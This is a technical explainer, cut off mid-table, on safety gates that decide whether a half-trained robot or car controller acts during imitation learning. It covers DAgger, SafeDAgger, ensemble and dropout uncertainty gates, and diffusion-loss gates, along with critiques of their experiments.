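# Safety gates on a learner's actions during training on robots and vehicles

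## Why a learner on a real machine needs a gate

A safety gate is a rule that runs on a robot or vehicle while it is still learning. At every time step, the rule determines whether the machine carries out the action its half-trained controller proposes. If the rule rejects the action, a human driver, a simpler controller, or the brakes take over. Gates matter because some of the best training methods require a machine to act before it has learned to act well.

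When a car learns to steer, its *state* at each moment consists of its position on the road, its heading and speed, the lanes, and the other traffic. The car's software rarely has access to all of this. It works from an *observation*, such as one frame from a front-facing camera, and returns an *action*, here a number between −1 and 1 for the angle of the steering wheel. A *policy* is the function that turns observations into actions, and a *rollout* is the sequence of states and actions that results when a policy drives for T time steps. The *learner* is the policy in training, and the *expert* is the human or hand-written controller whose driving the learner should reproduce. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016), which introduced a gate called SafeDAgger, describes a simulated car in these terms and adds the idea of the states that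 a given policy can reach. A learner reaches more states than a good driver, who reaches few because they do not let the car drift towards the verge.

### Why copying a good driver fails

Behaviour cloning, the obvious way to teach the car, trains a neural network on recordings of the expert's driving to reproduce the expert's steering angle for each camera frame. Even if the network fits the recordings very well, the car can still leave the road because of compounding error. A slight error puts the car half a metre to the left of anywhere the expert drove. The next frame then resembles nothing in the recordings, so the next steering angle is closer to a guess, and the car drifts further.

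*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes a small quadrotor that learned to fly through woods from a human pilot's demonstrations. The pilot swerved early, so the demonstrations mostly showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller was less accurate, and the drone ended up heading for trees at closer range than the pilot ever had, where it needed a hard turn that was not in its training data.

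*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard measure of the damage. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, a drive of T steps would contain about Tε mistakes. But one mistake can leave the learner lost for the rest of the drive, so its expected number of mistakes can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. At five steering commands a second, a one-minute drive has T = 300. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes is 0.3 if they have no effect on later steps, and up to 90 if they do. That is a worst case, though in some problems the number does grow with the square of T. More recordings of the same kind do not help much either. On a floating track in the racing game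 Super Tux Kart, a learner that only copied the expert did not improve as Ross and colleagues added laps, because the laps were all very similar and contained no examples of how to recover from the learner's own mistakes.

The problem may be even worse for steering. The T² bound counts actions as right or wrong, which suits button presses, but a steering angle is a real number and the learner never matches it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error can then grow exponentially with T, even if the machine itself damps out disturbances and the expert is smooth and deterministic. In their proof, there are two possible machines, each with its own expert, and the learner has too little data to tell which machine it has. It must apply corrections to imitate the expert, but any corrections it chooses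 destabilise one of the two machines. When they simulated a system of this kind, sending no commands did better in the end than any of the learned policies.

The theorem covers only learners that are smooth and deterministic, or nearly so. It need not apply to policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) or sample actions from a generative model, or to a learner whose demonstrations happen to spread widely over the states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the exponential result and studies such remedies. Copying can therefore still work, and much current robotics relies on it. If the machine is unstable, however, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth, so somebody has to let the learner act.

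### DAgger and its coin toss

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, does so. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in their 2010 paper, and most of the gates in the imitation literature are modifications of it. The idea is to collect the expert's advice in the states that the learner itself brings about:

1. Record the expert's driving and fit a first learner to it.
2. Send the car out again, with the learner in control for some or all of the time.
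3. For every state the car visited, ask the expert for the right steering angle there, and store it with the observation.
4. Pool the new pairs with all the earlier ones and retrain the learner on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a number of rounds, then keep the version that performs best on validation.

In step 2 a mixing rule determines who steers. In round i the car follows the policy

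πᵢ = βᵢ π* + (1 − βᵢ) π̂ᵢ

where π* is the expert and π̂ᵢ the current learner. At each time step the car executes the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the learner's with probability 1 − βᵢ. Usually β is 1 in the first round and falls from there, either by a constant factor each round or straight to zero. The theory asks only that its average over the rounds tend to zero.

In the kart game, with about a thousand labelled frames per round, the learner almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never after fifteen. The guarantee also improves. Given enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error that remains on the pooled data. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can steer back from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra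 cost grows only in proportion to T. If not, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows as T². No expert can steer back from a wrong action that puts the car into a wall. The kart never faced this problem because the game put it back in the middle of the track after every fall.

The mixing rule takes no account of the road. Ross and colleagues kept the expert partly in control to get better data, not for safety, because early learners make many mistakes and visit states that stop mattering once the policy improves. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., Mario travelled an average distance of 3030 per stage when β was halved each round, against 2980 when it was dropped to zero at once. Ross and colleagues thought this was probably because the expert's occasional moves freed Mario when he was stuck against an obstacle, which made the data more varied.

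On a real car, the rule that decides whether the expert or the learner acts has to take danger into account. *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) points out that if the expert is chosen at random with probability β, the car carries out the learner's action with probability 1 − β, however dangerous that action is. With β at 0.9 and five commands a second, the chance that the expert makes all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. The learner therefore acts at least once in about 41 per cent of seconds, even beside a cliff. The same rule gives the expert 90 per cent of the commands on an empty straight road, where the learner could do no harm.

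Raising β does not solve the problem, because at β = 1 the expert does all the driving and DAgger becomes behaviour cloning again, with its compounding error. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) replace the coin with a human who watches and takes over. They question whether any value of β gives an acceptable trade-off between safe training and a good final policy. Their doubt seems justified, because DAgger fixes compounding error by sending the learner into unfamiliar states, where an undertrained policy is most likely to break something.

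After the first round of the drone flights, the learner flew the aircraft while the software recorded the pilot's joystick commands as labels without executing them. With no feedback from the aircraft, pilots tended to turn too hard, and the team replayed the video at a third of its speed so that the pilot could keep up. A more serious problem was that DAgger, taken literally, needs data from every situation the learner gets into, including crashes. Ross and colleagues therefore let the pilot take over or force an emergency landing, and accepted data from only the part of the flight that stayed within a safe region. They argue that DAgger's guarantee still holds as long as some learnable policy can stay inside that region. Indoors, the pilot no longer had to step in after the third round. In the woods, on a light tether, the drone still averaged only 40 to 50 metres between failures.

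### The four parts of a gate

The pilot who could force a landing was an improvised gate. Menda and colleagues treat the choice of who acts as a replaceable component of DAgger, so one can replace the coin toss with another decision rule without changing the labelling, pooling or retraining. A gate is a rule that replaces the coin toss and makes the choice depend on the situation. In its simplest form, the learner acts if some number q is at most a threshold τ, and otherwise the fallback acts. Designing a gate means choosing four things.

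The *quantity* q is what the gate predicts or measures. Ideally it would be the probability that the car gets into an unsafe state if the learner acts now. Nobody can compute that without a good model of the car and the traffic, so designers use substitutes. One is deviation, the distance between the learner's steering angle and the expert's in the same state. Another is doubt, the learner's uncertainty about its own action. A third is task risk, the estimated chance that the learner will fail the task from the current state. Any of these can fail to match the actual danger. For example, a learner in an empty car park may steer quite differently from the expert without endangering anyone.

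The gate computes q from its *observation*, which need not be the same as the learner's. In Zhang and Cho's simulator, the expert gets the exact positions of the other cars, while the learner gets only pixels. A gate that uses the same pixels has the same blind spots. In the sparser of the two woods, 29.3 per cent of the drone's failures came from its camera's narrow view, typically when it turned away from one tree and hit another. A gate using only that camera would also have had no view of the second tree.

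The *threshold* τ sets how much deviation, doubt or risk the gate allows, and so determines the *permitted set*, the states in which the learner may act. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) argues that a single threshold on deviation is too strict far from danger and too lax close to it. This is because a steering error that hardly matters in the middle of a wide road can put the car into a wall beside a narrow one.

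The *fallback* is whatever controls the machine when the gate blocks the learner. In imitation learning it is usually the expert, but it can also be a backup controller, a policy trained to recover, or simply stopping the machine. The gate can only protect the machine in situations the fallback can recover from. If the car is already sliding when the driver takes over, a correct prediction of danger helps little.

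The designer must also choose who operates the gate. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual distinction between human-gated and robot-gated control. In human-gated control, a person watches the machine and takes over when they see fit, judging for themselves what quantity to monitor and what threshold to apply. This requires continuous attention, so it cannot be used where a few people must supervise many robots. In robot-gated control, the system computes the quantity itself and requests help, which frees the person from watching, but the requests may come at the wrong moments. In a driving simulator, *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found that an uncertainty estimate did not match the moments when a human-gated rule would intervene.

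All of this assumes an expert that the gate can compare the learner with and hand control to. Trial-and-error learning, or *reinforcement learning*, does not require one. The learner receives a numerical reward for what happens and adjusts its policy to earn more of it. It is not limited by an expert's skill, whereas an imitator is seldom better than the driver it copies, but it needs a gate even more. Zhang and Cho describe a driving reward that is 1 for a run without a crash and 0 otherwise, and a car with only that signal to learn from would have to crash to learn anything. Without an expert, the gate cannot measure how far the learner deviates from one, so it has to estimate future harm directly, from past experience or from a model of the machine.

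### Two kinds of error, with different costs

A gate can make two kinds of error. A *false permit* lets the learner act when doing so leads to harm, and a *false stop* takes control when the learner would have done no harm. In the kart game, both errors have similarly minor consequences. On a physical car, a false permit can wreck the vehicle or injure someone, and it ends the rollout, so there may be no more data that day.

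False stops cost time. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the expected number of handovers in an episode, L the delay of switching to the human and back, and I the number of actions the human takes per intervention. With a delay of ten steps and fifteen actions, each needless handover uses up 25 steps, or five seconds at five commands a second. That is tolerable once and exhausting two hundred times a day.

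The gate's threshold should depend on how much worse a crash is than a false stop. If p is the chance that the learner's action leads to a crash, the gate should take control when p exceeds c_stop / (c_stop + c_permit), where c_stop is the loss from a false stop and c_permit is the loss from permitting an action that leads to a crash. Suppose a crash is as bad as a thousand handovers. The gate should then take control once p passes roughly one in a thousand, and about 999 in 1,000 of the stops it makes at that threshold will be false. A gate that often stops the learner needlessly may therefore be set correctly. For the same reason, a single accuracy figure that adds the two errors together is a poor guide to whether a gate is fit for a real machine.

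Less obviously, false stops also hinder learning, because each one keeps the learner out of a state it could have visited safely and learned from. In the extreme case, a gate that never lets the learner act has no false permits but collects only expert driving, so training becomes behaviour cloning again. False stops are also harder to count than false permits, which cause visible damage such as a dented car. After a false stop, the log shows only uneventful expert driving, and nobody can tell from it whether the learner would have managed. Finding out requires letting the learner continue, which is easy in a simulator but seldom acceptable on a road.

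## A learned safety classifier in driving: SafeDAgger

A gate based on deviation measures how far the learner's steering is from the expert's, so the expert has to supply a steering command in every frame. That is little less work than driving. SafeDAgger avoids this by training a second neural network, a *safety classifier*, to predict from the camera image whether the learner will steer differently from the expert. The classifier's output determines who drives and which frames go into the training data.

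### From two steering angles to a label

Zhang and Cho square the distance between the two actions. With φ(s) for the camera image in state s, the deviation of the learner π from the expert π* is

ε(π, π*, φ(s)) = ‖π(φ(s)) − π*(φ(s))‖²

In SafeDAgger's driving experiment, the deviation ε depends only on the steering angle, although the learner also decides whether to brake. A state gets the label 1 (safe) if ε is at most a threshold τ, and 0 (unsafe) otherwise.

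Zhang and Cho set τ to 0.0025, which allows a steering difference of up to √0.0025 = 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the learner steers at 0.12 and the expert at 0.05, the difference is 0.07. Its square, 0.0049, is nearly twice the threshold, so the state is labeled unsafe. If the learner steered at 0.09 instead, the squared difference would be 0.04² = 0.0016 and the state would be labeled safe.

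Zhang and Cho chose τ from a histogram of the first learner's squared errors, without using crash data. They wanted roughly a fifth of the initial examples labelled unsafe, and a τ of 0.0025 labels 77.70 per cent of them safe. "Unsafe" therefore means that the learner's error is among its larger ones.

The classifier outputs a probability p that the state is safe, and its training minimises the binary cross-entropy over N labelled examples:

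ℓ = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Here y is the label. For an unsafe state, a p of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, while a p of 0.2 adds only 0.22, so confident mistakes add the most. The loss is symmetrical, so a p of 0.9 for an unsafe state adds as much as a p of 0.1 for a safe one. Zhang and Cho weight the two errors equally, but a gate for a real car would have to weight them unequally.

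The software uses the expert's steering only to compute the classifier's training labels. Each stored frame includes the expert's angle, so after each round of retraining, the software can run the new learner over the old frames and relabel them without asking the expert again. On the track, the classifier receives only the current camera image, in the form of the driving network's internal features, and outputs safe or unsafe. If it also needed the expert's angle, the classifier would be unnecessary, because subtracting one angle from the other would give the exact deviation. A human expert would also have to keep steering a car that does not respond, which the drone pilots in the woods did badly.

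### The classifier in the training loop

SafeDAgger keeps DAgger's cycle of driving, labelling and retraining but changes two of its steps:

1. Record the expert's driving for the learner (the set D₀) and again for the classifier (the set D_safe).
2. Fit the learner to D₀. Label every frame in both sets by its deviation and fit the classifier to them.
3. Send the car out. In each frame the learner steers if the classifier outputs safe, and the expert steers if it outputs unsafe.
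4. Keep only the frames that the classifier marked unsafe, with the expert's steering, and add them to the learner's data.
5. Retrain the learner on the enlarged set. Relabel that set and D_safe, and retrain the classifier.
6. Repeat from step 3.

Step 3 replaces random switching between the expert and the learner. Zhang (2019) adds in his doctoral thesis, *End-to-end Learning for Autonomous Driving*, that the expert often keeps control for longer stretches than under random switching, which suits a human driver better.

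Step 4 is the larger departure from DAgger, which asks for a label in every state the car visits. Zhang and Cho reason that frames the learner already handles well add little, so training on only the hard ones loses nothing important. They also conjecture that this selection works as an automatic curriculum, because each new classifier picks out the frames the current learner handles poorly.

This selection has a drawback that Zhang and Cho do not discuss. When the classifier wrongly outputs safe, the learner keeps driving with a bad steering angle, and neither network trains on the mistake because only frames the classifier marks unsafe enter the data. Under plain DAgger, the expert would have labelled that frame and the next learner would have trained on it. In SafeDAgger, a false stop only adds an easy example, but a false permit puts the car at risk and leaves the blind spot in place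 for the next round, unless training on similar frames happens to remove it.

SafeDAgger uses the same classifier output to decide when the expert takes over and which states to label, but these decisions can be made separately. *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bicer, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2020) partly separates them. Its classifier, tested in the driving simulator AirSim, has one safe class and six unsafe ones, for left turns, right turns and straight driving, each at low and high speed. In each round, the researchers score how weak the learner is in each class and collect expert labels mainly in the two weakest. These were always turns, since the initial data already contained plenty of straight road. They report significantly better driving than with SafeDAgger for the same number of expert samples. But their rule also lets the learner keep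 driving in some of the classes marked unsafe, if its average error there is small. That may be sensible for collecting data, but it makes the meaning of "unsafe" even less precise.

Zhang and Cho say that SafeDAgger inherits much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee if τ rises gradually over the rounds. Once τ exceeds every possible deviation, the classifier always outputs safe and the learner does all the driving, as in DAgger with β at zero. Taken literally, step 4 would then keep no frames, so the selection would also have to be dropped. The experiment kept τ fixed, so the guarantee does not apply to its results.

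### Ten tracks in a racing simulator

Zhang and Cho ran the experiment in TORCS, an open-source car racing simulator, and repainted the road surfaces to look like highways of up to three lanes. They collected training data on seven tracks and tested on three others. The expert was a short program that kept to its lane until a slower car came within a set distance. It then moved to the left lane if that was free, otherwise to the right lane, and braked if neither was free. Another 40 cars on each training track followed the same rules. According to Zhang's thesis, each had its own randomly chosen top speed, so cars often overtook one another.

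After the initial imitation stage, SafeDAgger ran three rounds, collecting 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 frames that the classifier had marked unsafe. For comparison, DAgger collected up to 390,000 frames a round, and Zhang and Cho randomly sampled the same numbers from them. Each trained learner drove up to three laps on each test track, with and without traffic, alone and with the safety gate. A run ended when the car left the track, and damage accumulated whenever it hit another car.

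The first learner, trained only on the expert's recordings, could not drive reliably alone. With the classifier and the expert as backup, it completed all its laps without damage, and the expert drove only 7.11 per cent of the time without traffic and 10.81 per cent with traffic. After the third round, the SafeDAgger learner drove perfectly on its own. The DAgger learner improved more slowly, and a learner trained on increasing amounts of the expert's own driving never drove well. The expert's share of the driving fell from round to round, faster with SafeDAgger than with DAgger.

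The comparison with DAgger shows that the learner improved more with 70,000 frames from the gated car than with 70,000 random frames from an ungated one. Both the driver and the choice of frames differed between the two methods, so the comparison does not show why, and the curriculum explanation remains a conjecture. DAgger ran with β at zero after the initial stage, so its learner drove without help. A third arm, with a gate that handed control to the expert at random about a tenth of the time, would have tested whether the classifier's choice of moments mattered.

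The saving in expert labour is harder to judge. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2017), the conference version of the SafeDAgger paper, reports that DAgger made up to 39 times as many expert queries as SafeDAgger. That ratio comes from the last round, in which the expert labelled 390,000 frames for DAgger but training used only 10,000 of them. In the first two rounds, the same count gives a ratio of 13. But the discarded frames don't need labels. When the learner does all the driving, one could draw the 10,000 frames first and query the expert only for those, and the two methods would then need the same number of labels. SafeDAgger would still produce the better learner, which seems a sounder argument for it.

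In one further run, the classifier learned to predict deviation one second ahead. A human fallback would need such advance warning, because a person cannot take the wheel within the simulator's control interval of a thirtieth of a second. At 50 miles an hour, about the top of the range for which Zhang and Cho consider that interval adequate, a car covers about 22 metres in a second. They report only "a similar trend" for this run, without figures, and conclude that SafeDAgger is realistic for deployment. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one run in which the fallback was still a program that took over instantly. Zhang and Cho's slides list real-world evaluation as future work.

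### Whether the learner avoided catastrophe

Zhang and Cho conclude that SafeDAgger lets a learner train "without any catastrophic experience". Earlier in the paper, they say that the gate avoids dangerous situations if a good safety classifier is available. It is unclear whether theirs was good, because they report neither its error rate nor the number of crashes during data collection. Even an accuracy figure would need careful interpretation, since a classifier that always output "safe" would be right on 77.70 per cent of the initial examples but would never intervene.

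The gated laps on the test tracks went perfectly, but they are indirect evidence, and there were at most nine in each traffic condition. A car that failed on a quarter of its laps would still complete nine in a row about one time in thirteen. Data collection involved far more driving. If the expert drove about the same share of the time as in the test with traffic, collecting the first 30,000 unsafe frames took around 280,000 frames of driving, or two and a half hours at 30 frames a second. The learner was also at its worst during this stage, and the damage during collection would have been the most direct test of the claim.

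The deviation rule labelled 22 per cent of the initial examples unsafe for the first learner, yet the classifier stopped the same learner only 7 to 11 per cent of the time on the test tracks. The published figures do not show why these rates differ. The test tracks may have been easier, the expert's interventions may have kept the car out of trouble, or the classifier may have missed many of the states it should have marked unsafe.

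A related project on real roads gives a reason to suspect missed states. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a driving network on video from Switzerland, then trained a second network to predict whether the first would deviate from the human driver's actions within the next two seconds. They used the second network to warn a driver, not to control training. They split their recordings into three equal parts, one for the driving network, one for the failure predictor and one for testing, because a driving network's errors on its own training data are too small to reflect its real failures.

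SafeDAgger has only half of this protection. D_safe is separate from the learner's training data, which Zhang and Cho argue makes the classifier more robust to unseen states. But D_safe contains only the expert's driving. The frames from the learner's own excursions, where danger is most likely, are all in the set on which the learner has just trained. Training reduces the learner's errors on these frames, so they come to be labelled safe, and the classifier learns to treat such states as safe. It is unknown how much this mattered in TORCS. Holding back some of the gated car's frames from the learner's training would have been an easy fix.

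Zhang's thesis raises the opposite worry, that the classifier might hand control to the expert so often that the learner hardly drives. He suggests lowering τ to prevent this, though this would make driving less safe. But under his own definition of the label, a lower τ marks more states unsafe, so τ would have to be raised. He also points out that the expert's share of the driving fell during training although τ stayed the same. This could mean that the learner improved, but a classifier that was growing too lenient would produce the same curve.

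### Deviation and danger

Even if the classifier predicted deviation perfectly, the gate would be only as reliable as the assumption that steering like the expert is safe and steering differently is unsafe.

The rule fails most clearly with braking, because it compares only steering. When a slower car is ahead and both neighbouring lanes are full, the expert in TORCS goes straight on and brakes. A learner that goes straight on without braking has a deviation of zero, so the rule labels the state safe right up to the collision. Hecker et al. and Bicer et al. compare speed as well as steering, which fixes this particular problem.

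Overtaking is more troublesome because a driver can pass a slower car on either side, as Zhang points out in a later chapter of his thesis, but the average of the two manoeuvres hits the car. For example, passing on the left might take a steering angle of −0.2 and passing on the right 0.2. If the expert goes left and the learner goes right, the deviation is 0.16. If the learner steers straight at the car, the deviation is only 0.04, so the collision counts as closer to the expert's action than the safe pass does. At τ = 0.0025 both get the label unsafe, but at a threshold of 0.1 the gate would stop the safe pass and permit the crash. The experiment largely avoided this problem because its scripted expert always tried the left lane first, but Zhang and Cho designed the method for human experts, whose choices vary.

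Deviation is also calculated separately for each frame, although steering errors add up across frames. A learner that alternates between steering 0.06 too far left and 0.06 too far right exceeds the threshold in every frame (a deviation of 0.0036), even though the car barely wobbles. If the learner always steers 0.04 too far left, the deviation stays below the threshold (0.0016) while the car drifts towards the verge. Whether the car reaches the verge depends on how strongly the learner steers back once it is off-centre.

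Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, describe the same contrast between random and one-sided errors. They trained a range of driving networks in the urban simulator CARLA and compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with how well it then drove. The correlation was weak, and two networks with the same error could drive very differently. Measures other than plain squared error predicted driving quality more than 60 per cent better. The study concerns averages over whole drives, so it bears only indirectly on a frame-by-frame gate. Still, SafeDAgger thresholds squared steering error, which is a poor guide to driving even when averaged over hours.

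A survey of the field, *Is it Safe to Drive?* (2018), objects that labels like those of Hecker and colleagues depend heavily on the driving model and give barely any insight into what makes a scene hazardous. Dependence on the model is hardly a fault in a gate, which has to fit one particular learner and, in SafeDAgger, gets new labels whenever that learner changes. The lack of insight is more serious. Zhang and Cho looked at twenty frames that the first classifier had sorted and concluded that it seemed to respond to other cars and the start of a sharp bend. Both are reasonable things to be wary of, but they are also where the expert turns the wheel, so a classifier trained on steering differences would find them whether or not they were dangerous. Zhang's thesis allows for other measures, such as the distance to surrounding objects, but the experiments did not try any.

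In the EnsembleDAgger paper, Menda and colleagues tested the deviation rule without the classifier. They queried the expert at every step and computed the true deviation, which is equivalent to giving SafeDAgger a perfect classifier. They used a simulated pendulum with a weak motor, which the expert can bring to rest only from some combinations of angle and speed. A run fails if the pendulum leaves that region, because even the expert cannot then recover it. They repeated six rounds of training 30 times, and failures occurred at both thresholds they tried. When they mapped the states in which the rule let the learner act, they found scattered patches far from the training data, where the learner's output was close to the expert's only by chance. Many of these patches were dangerous. Tightening the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced the failures, but the learner then learned less.

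## Using the learner's own uncertainty to decide who acts

The deviation rule let the pendulum learner act in scattered states far from its training data, where its output matched the expert's only by chance. A gate can use the learner's uncertainty to exclude such states. Where the expert has labelled many similar states, any network that fits the data must output roughly the expert's action. Far from the data, the output is unconstrained, so two networks trained from different random initial weights may output quite different actions. EnsembleDAgger, the gate that Menda and colleagues propose as an improvement on the deviation rule, measures that disagreement.

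### Doubt from several networks

In EnsembleDAgger the learner is an *ensemble*, a set of M neural networks trained on the same expert data to do the same job. For each observation, network m proposes an action aₘ. The learner's action is the mean ā of the proposals, and its doubt is their variance:

σ² = (1/M) Σ (aₘ − ā)²

The learner acts only if it meets two conditions, where a* is the expert's action and χ the threshold on doubt:

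‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

Suppose five networks propose steering angles of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. Their mean is 0.04 and their variance is 0.0002. In another state they propose −0.30, −0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25. The mean is still 0.04, but the variance is 0.039, about 200 times as large. If the expert would steer at 0.04 in both states, the deviation is zero in both, so only the doubt condition stops the learner in the second state.

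A gate that uses only the doubt condition needs nothing from the expert while the learner drives. With both conditions, the expert has to supply an action at every step, either for comparison with the learner's action or to control the machine. Menda and colleagues count it as a saving that the comparison is needed only when doubt is low, but this seems to save the expert no work, because the expert is already driving when doubt is high.

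The variance substitutes for the error bars of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain farther from its data but is too slow for large datasets and camera images. To choose a substitute, Menda and colleagues used several methods to fit a wavy curve through eight points. Judged by eye, an ensemble of ten networks trained on plain squared error came as close to the Gaussian process as any other method they tried, with an eighth of the training the others received.

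The same group's earlier method, DropoutDAgger, gets its spread of actions from a single network. *Dropout* switches off a random subset of the network's units, so the network outputs a slightly different action on each pass. Menda and colleagues run N passes per observation and calculate the share of actions that lie within a distance τ of the expert's. If the share reaches a threshold p, the machine executes the learner's mean action. With ten passes and p at 0.6, at least six actions must lie within τ.

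DropoutDAgger was tested on a simulated car that had to find its way out of a room from noisy distance readings, while its expert knew the exact position. The method counted as safe if the learner and expert together did as well as the expert alone, which they did. The deviation rule was equally safe on this task but trained a worse learner. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the learner and expert together scored lower than the expert alone under the deviation rule, but not under DropoutDAgger.

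### Familiarity as a substitute for safety

High doubt means that a state is unlike the training data. Menda and colleagues link this to danger by assuming that an expert driver keeps a margin from walls and cliffs. The recordings then contain few states near them, so an unfamiliar state is more likely than a familiar one to be close to a wall, where the car has less room for error. The learner's permitted deviation from the expert should therefore shrink as its doubt grows, ideally smoothly. Menda and colleagues experimented with a smooth curve but settled for two fixed thresholds because they are easier to interpret.

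They acknowledge that the argument fails in "bottleneck" states, where the expert must often pass close to danger to reach its goal. For example, a delivery vehicle might drive through a narrow gateway on every run. The recordings contain hundreds of frames of the gateway, so the networks agree there and doubt is low, but an error of ten centimetres would scrape the wall. The doubt condition gives no protection, and the deviation condition applies the same τ as on the open road. The smooth curve would do even worse, since it permits the largest deviations where doubt is lowest. Such states are common in manipulation, where a robot must, for instance, bring a charger right up to the socket to plug it in.

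The learner can also be uncertain in states that are unfamiliar but harmless, such as an empty car park, and the gate then stops it unnecessarily. These false stops become less frequent with training, though only partly, because the expert takes over, its actions enter the training data, and the learner's uncertainty falls in the next round. In the gateway, by contrast, more data only lowers the uncertainty further and makes the gate more permissive.

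### The pendulum and the running robot

Menda and colleagues first compared the two conditions on the pendulum, setting χ and τ before each round so that both rules let the learner act in the same fraction of a grid of states. Under the doubt rule, the states where the learner could act clustered around the labelled ones. The learner moved the pendulum to the edge of this familiar region, where the expert took over, and no run entered a dangerous state. The learner trained this way could bring the pendulum to rest on its own from many more starting points than the one trained under the deviation rule.

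They then fixed the thresholds in advance, as an engineer would have to, with χ at 0.001 and an ensemble of ten networks. The doubt rule had no failures in 30 repetitions of six rounds, the same test in which the deviation rule failed at both of its thresholds. The learner also improved faster under the doubt rule, even though the deviation rule let it act in many times more states. Thirty repetitions cannot exclude a small failure rate, and the test covers only one value of χ. The pendulum also suits the method unusually well, because its expert is a formula with exactly one answer for every state, and the danger lies at the edge of the region where the expert can still recover, far from where the expert normally takes the pendulum.

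HalfCheetah is harder, with six joints to control and an expert that itself learned by trial and error. An ensemble of five networks trained for seven rounds, and each round added one run of at most 100 steps. Menda and colleagues tried five thresholds for each rule and repeated every setting 100 times. They recorded one score for the learner and expert together during training and another for the learner alone. For the same loss in the joint score, the doubt rule trained the better learner. Applying both conditions always protected the joint score better than either alone, but it improved the learner at only one of the five settings, and only slightly.

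As on the pendulum, the deviation rule used the expert's real actions, so neither experiment tests SafeDAgger's learned classifier. A bigger limitation is that HalfCheetah has no definition of safety. The score is the distance covered, so a high joint score means that the learner rarely disrupted the expert's running. Menda and colleagues also had no method for choosing the thresholds. HG-DAgger later supplied one for the doubt threshold.

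### An obstacle with two safe routes

EnsembleDAgger also assumes that the expert mostly does one thing in each state. Suppose instead that an obstacle stands in the middle of the lane and the expert steers past it at −0.3 or +0.3 equally often. A network trained on squared error settles on the angle a that minimises

½(a + 0.3)² + ½(a − 0.3)² = a² + 0.09

The minimum is at a = 0, which hits the obstacle. All the networks in the ensemble have the same training target, so with enough data they all output about 0 and their variance is close to zero. The learner therefore passes the doubt condition and drives into the obstacle, in a state that the recordings cover well. The deviation is 0.09 whichever side the expert takes, so a deviation threshold below 0.09 would stop the car, but only if the expert's action is available.

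Many current manipulation policies avoid the averaging because they are *generative*, meaning that they draw a random sample from the range of actions the expert might take, usually a whole sequence of movements at a time. At the obstacle, such a policy outputs −0.3 half the time and +0.3 the other half, and both are safe. Variance now fails in the opposite way. If five generative policies each draw one sample, all five pick the same side only 1 time in 16 (2 × ½⁵). The other 15 times, the variance is at least 0.058, and a gate with a lower threshold stops a learner that would have passed safely.

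Raising the threshold removes these false stops, but the higher threshold applies everywhere, including states where the networks disagree because they have no data. Variance adds together two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more demonstrations would reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from variety in the data themselves, such as the expert's free choice of side. The argument from familiarity applies only to epistemic uncertainty.

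### Denoising loss: Diff-DAgger

A *diffusion policy* is a generative policy that learns to remove noise. In training, one adds random noise to an expert's action sequence, and the network learns to predict what would restore it. In use, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up step by step until an action sequence remains. Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, turn the training error into a measure of doubt. For an observation o and an action sequence a, it is

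L(o, a) = E ‖f(ε, a, t) − f_θ(o, √αₜ a + √(1 − αₜ) ε, t)‖²

Here ε is the noise, t the stage of the noising process, and αₜ a factor that sets how much of the original sequence remains. The function f gives the correct prediction and f_θ the network's. E stands for the average over random draws of ε and t, 512 of them in the simulated tasks. The gate uses this *denoising loss* in three steps:

1. After each training round, compute L for every example in the training data and take a high quantile, usually the 99th percentile, as the threshold.
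2. During a run, let the policy generate an action sequence, add fresh noise to it, and compute L for the policy's own sequence.
3. Hand over to the expert if L exceeds the threshold K times in a row, where K is 1 or 2.

At the obstacle, the network has learned to restore both −0.3 and +0.3, so either action gives a loss like those in the training data and the learner carries on. Heavy noise hides which side the action came from, so the loss at a fork is somewhat higher than elsewhere. But the training examples at the fork have the same extra loss, and they help set the threshold. The gate needs only one policy and doesn't have to compare samples.

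To test it, Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated manipulation tasks until the policies succeeded about half the time. They then ran 100 episodes without help and recorded whether the gate would have triggered a request for the expert at any point. One task, pushing a T-shaped block, had a second version in which the demonstrations came from two experts, one tending to rotate the block clockwise and the other anticlockwise. For comparison, they measured the variance across five diffusion policies.

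| Task | Loss: failed episodes flagged | Loss: successful episodes left alone | Variance: failed episodes flagged | Variance: successful episodes left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% | 77% | 81% | 31% |
| Pushing, one expert | 83% | 92% | 100% | 11% |
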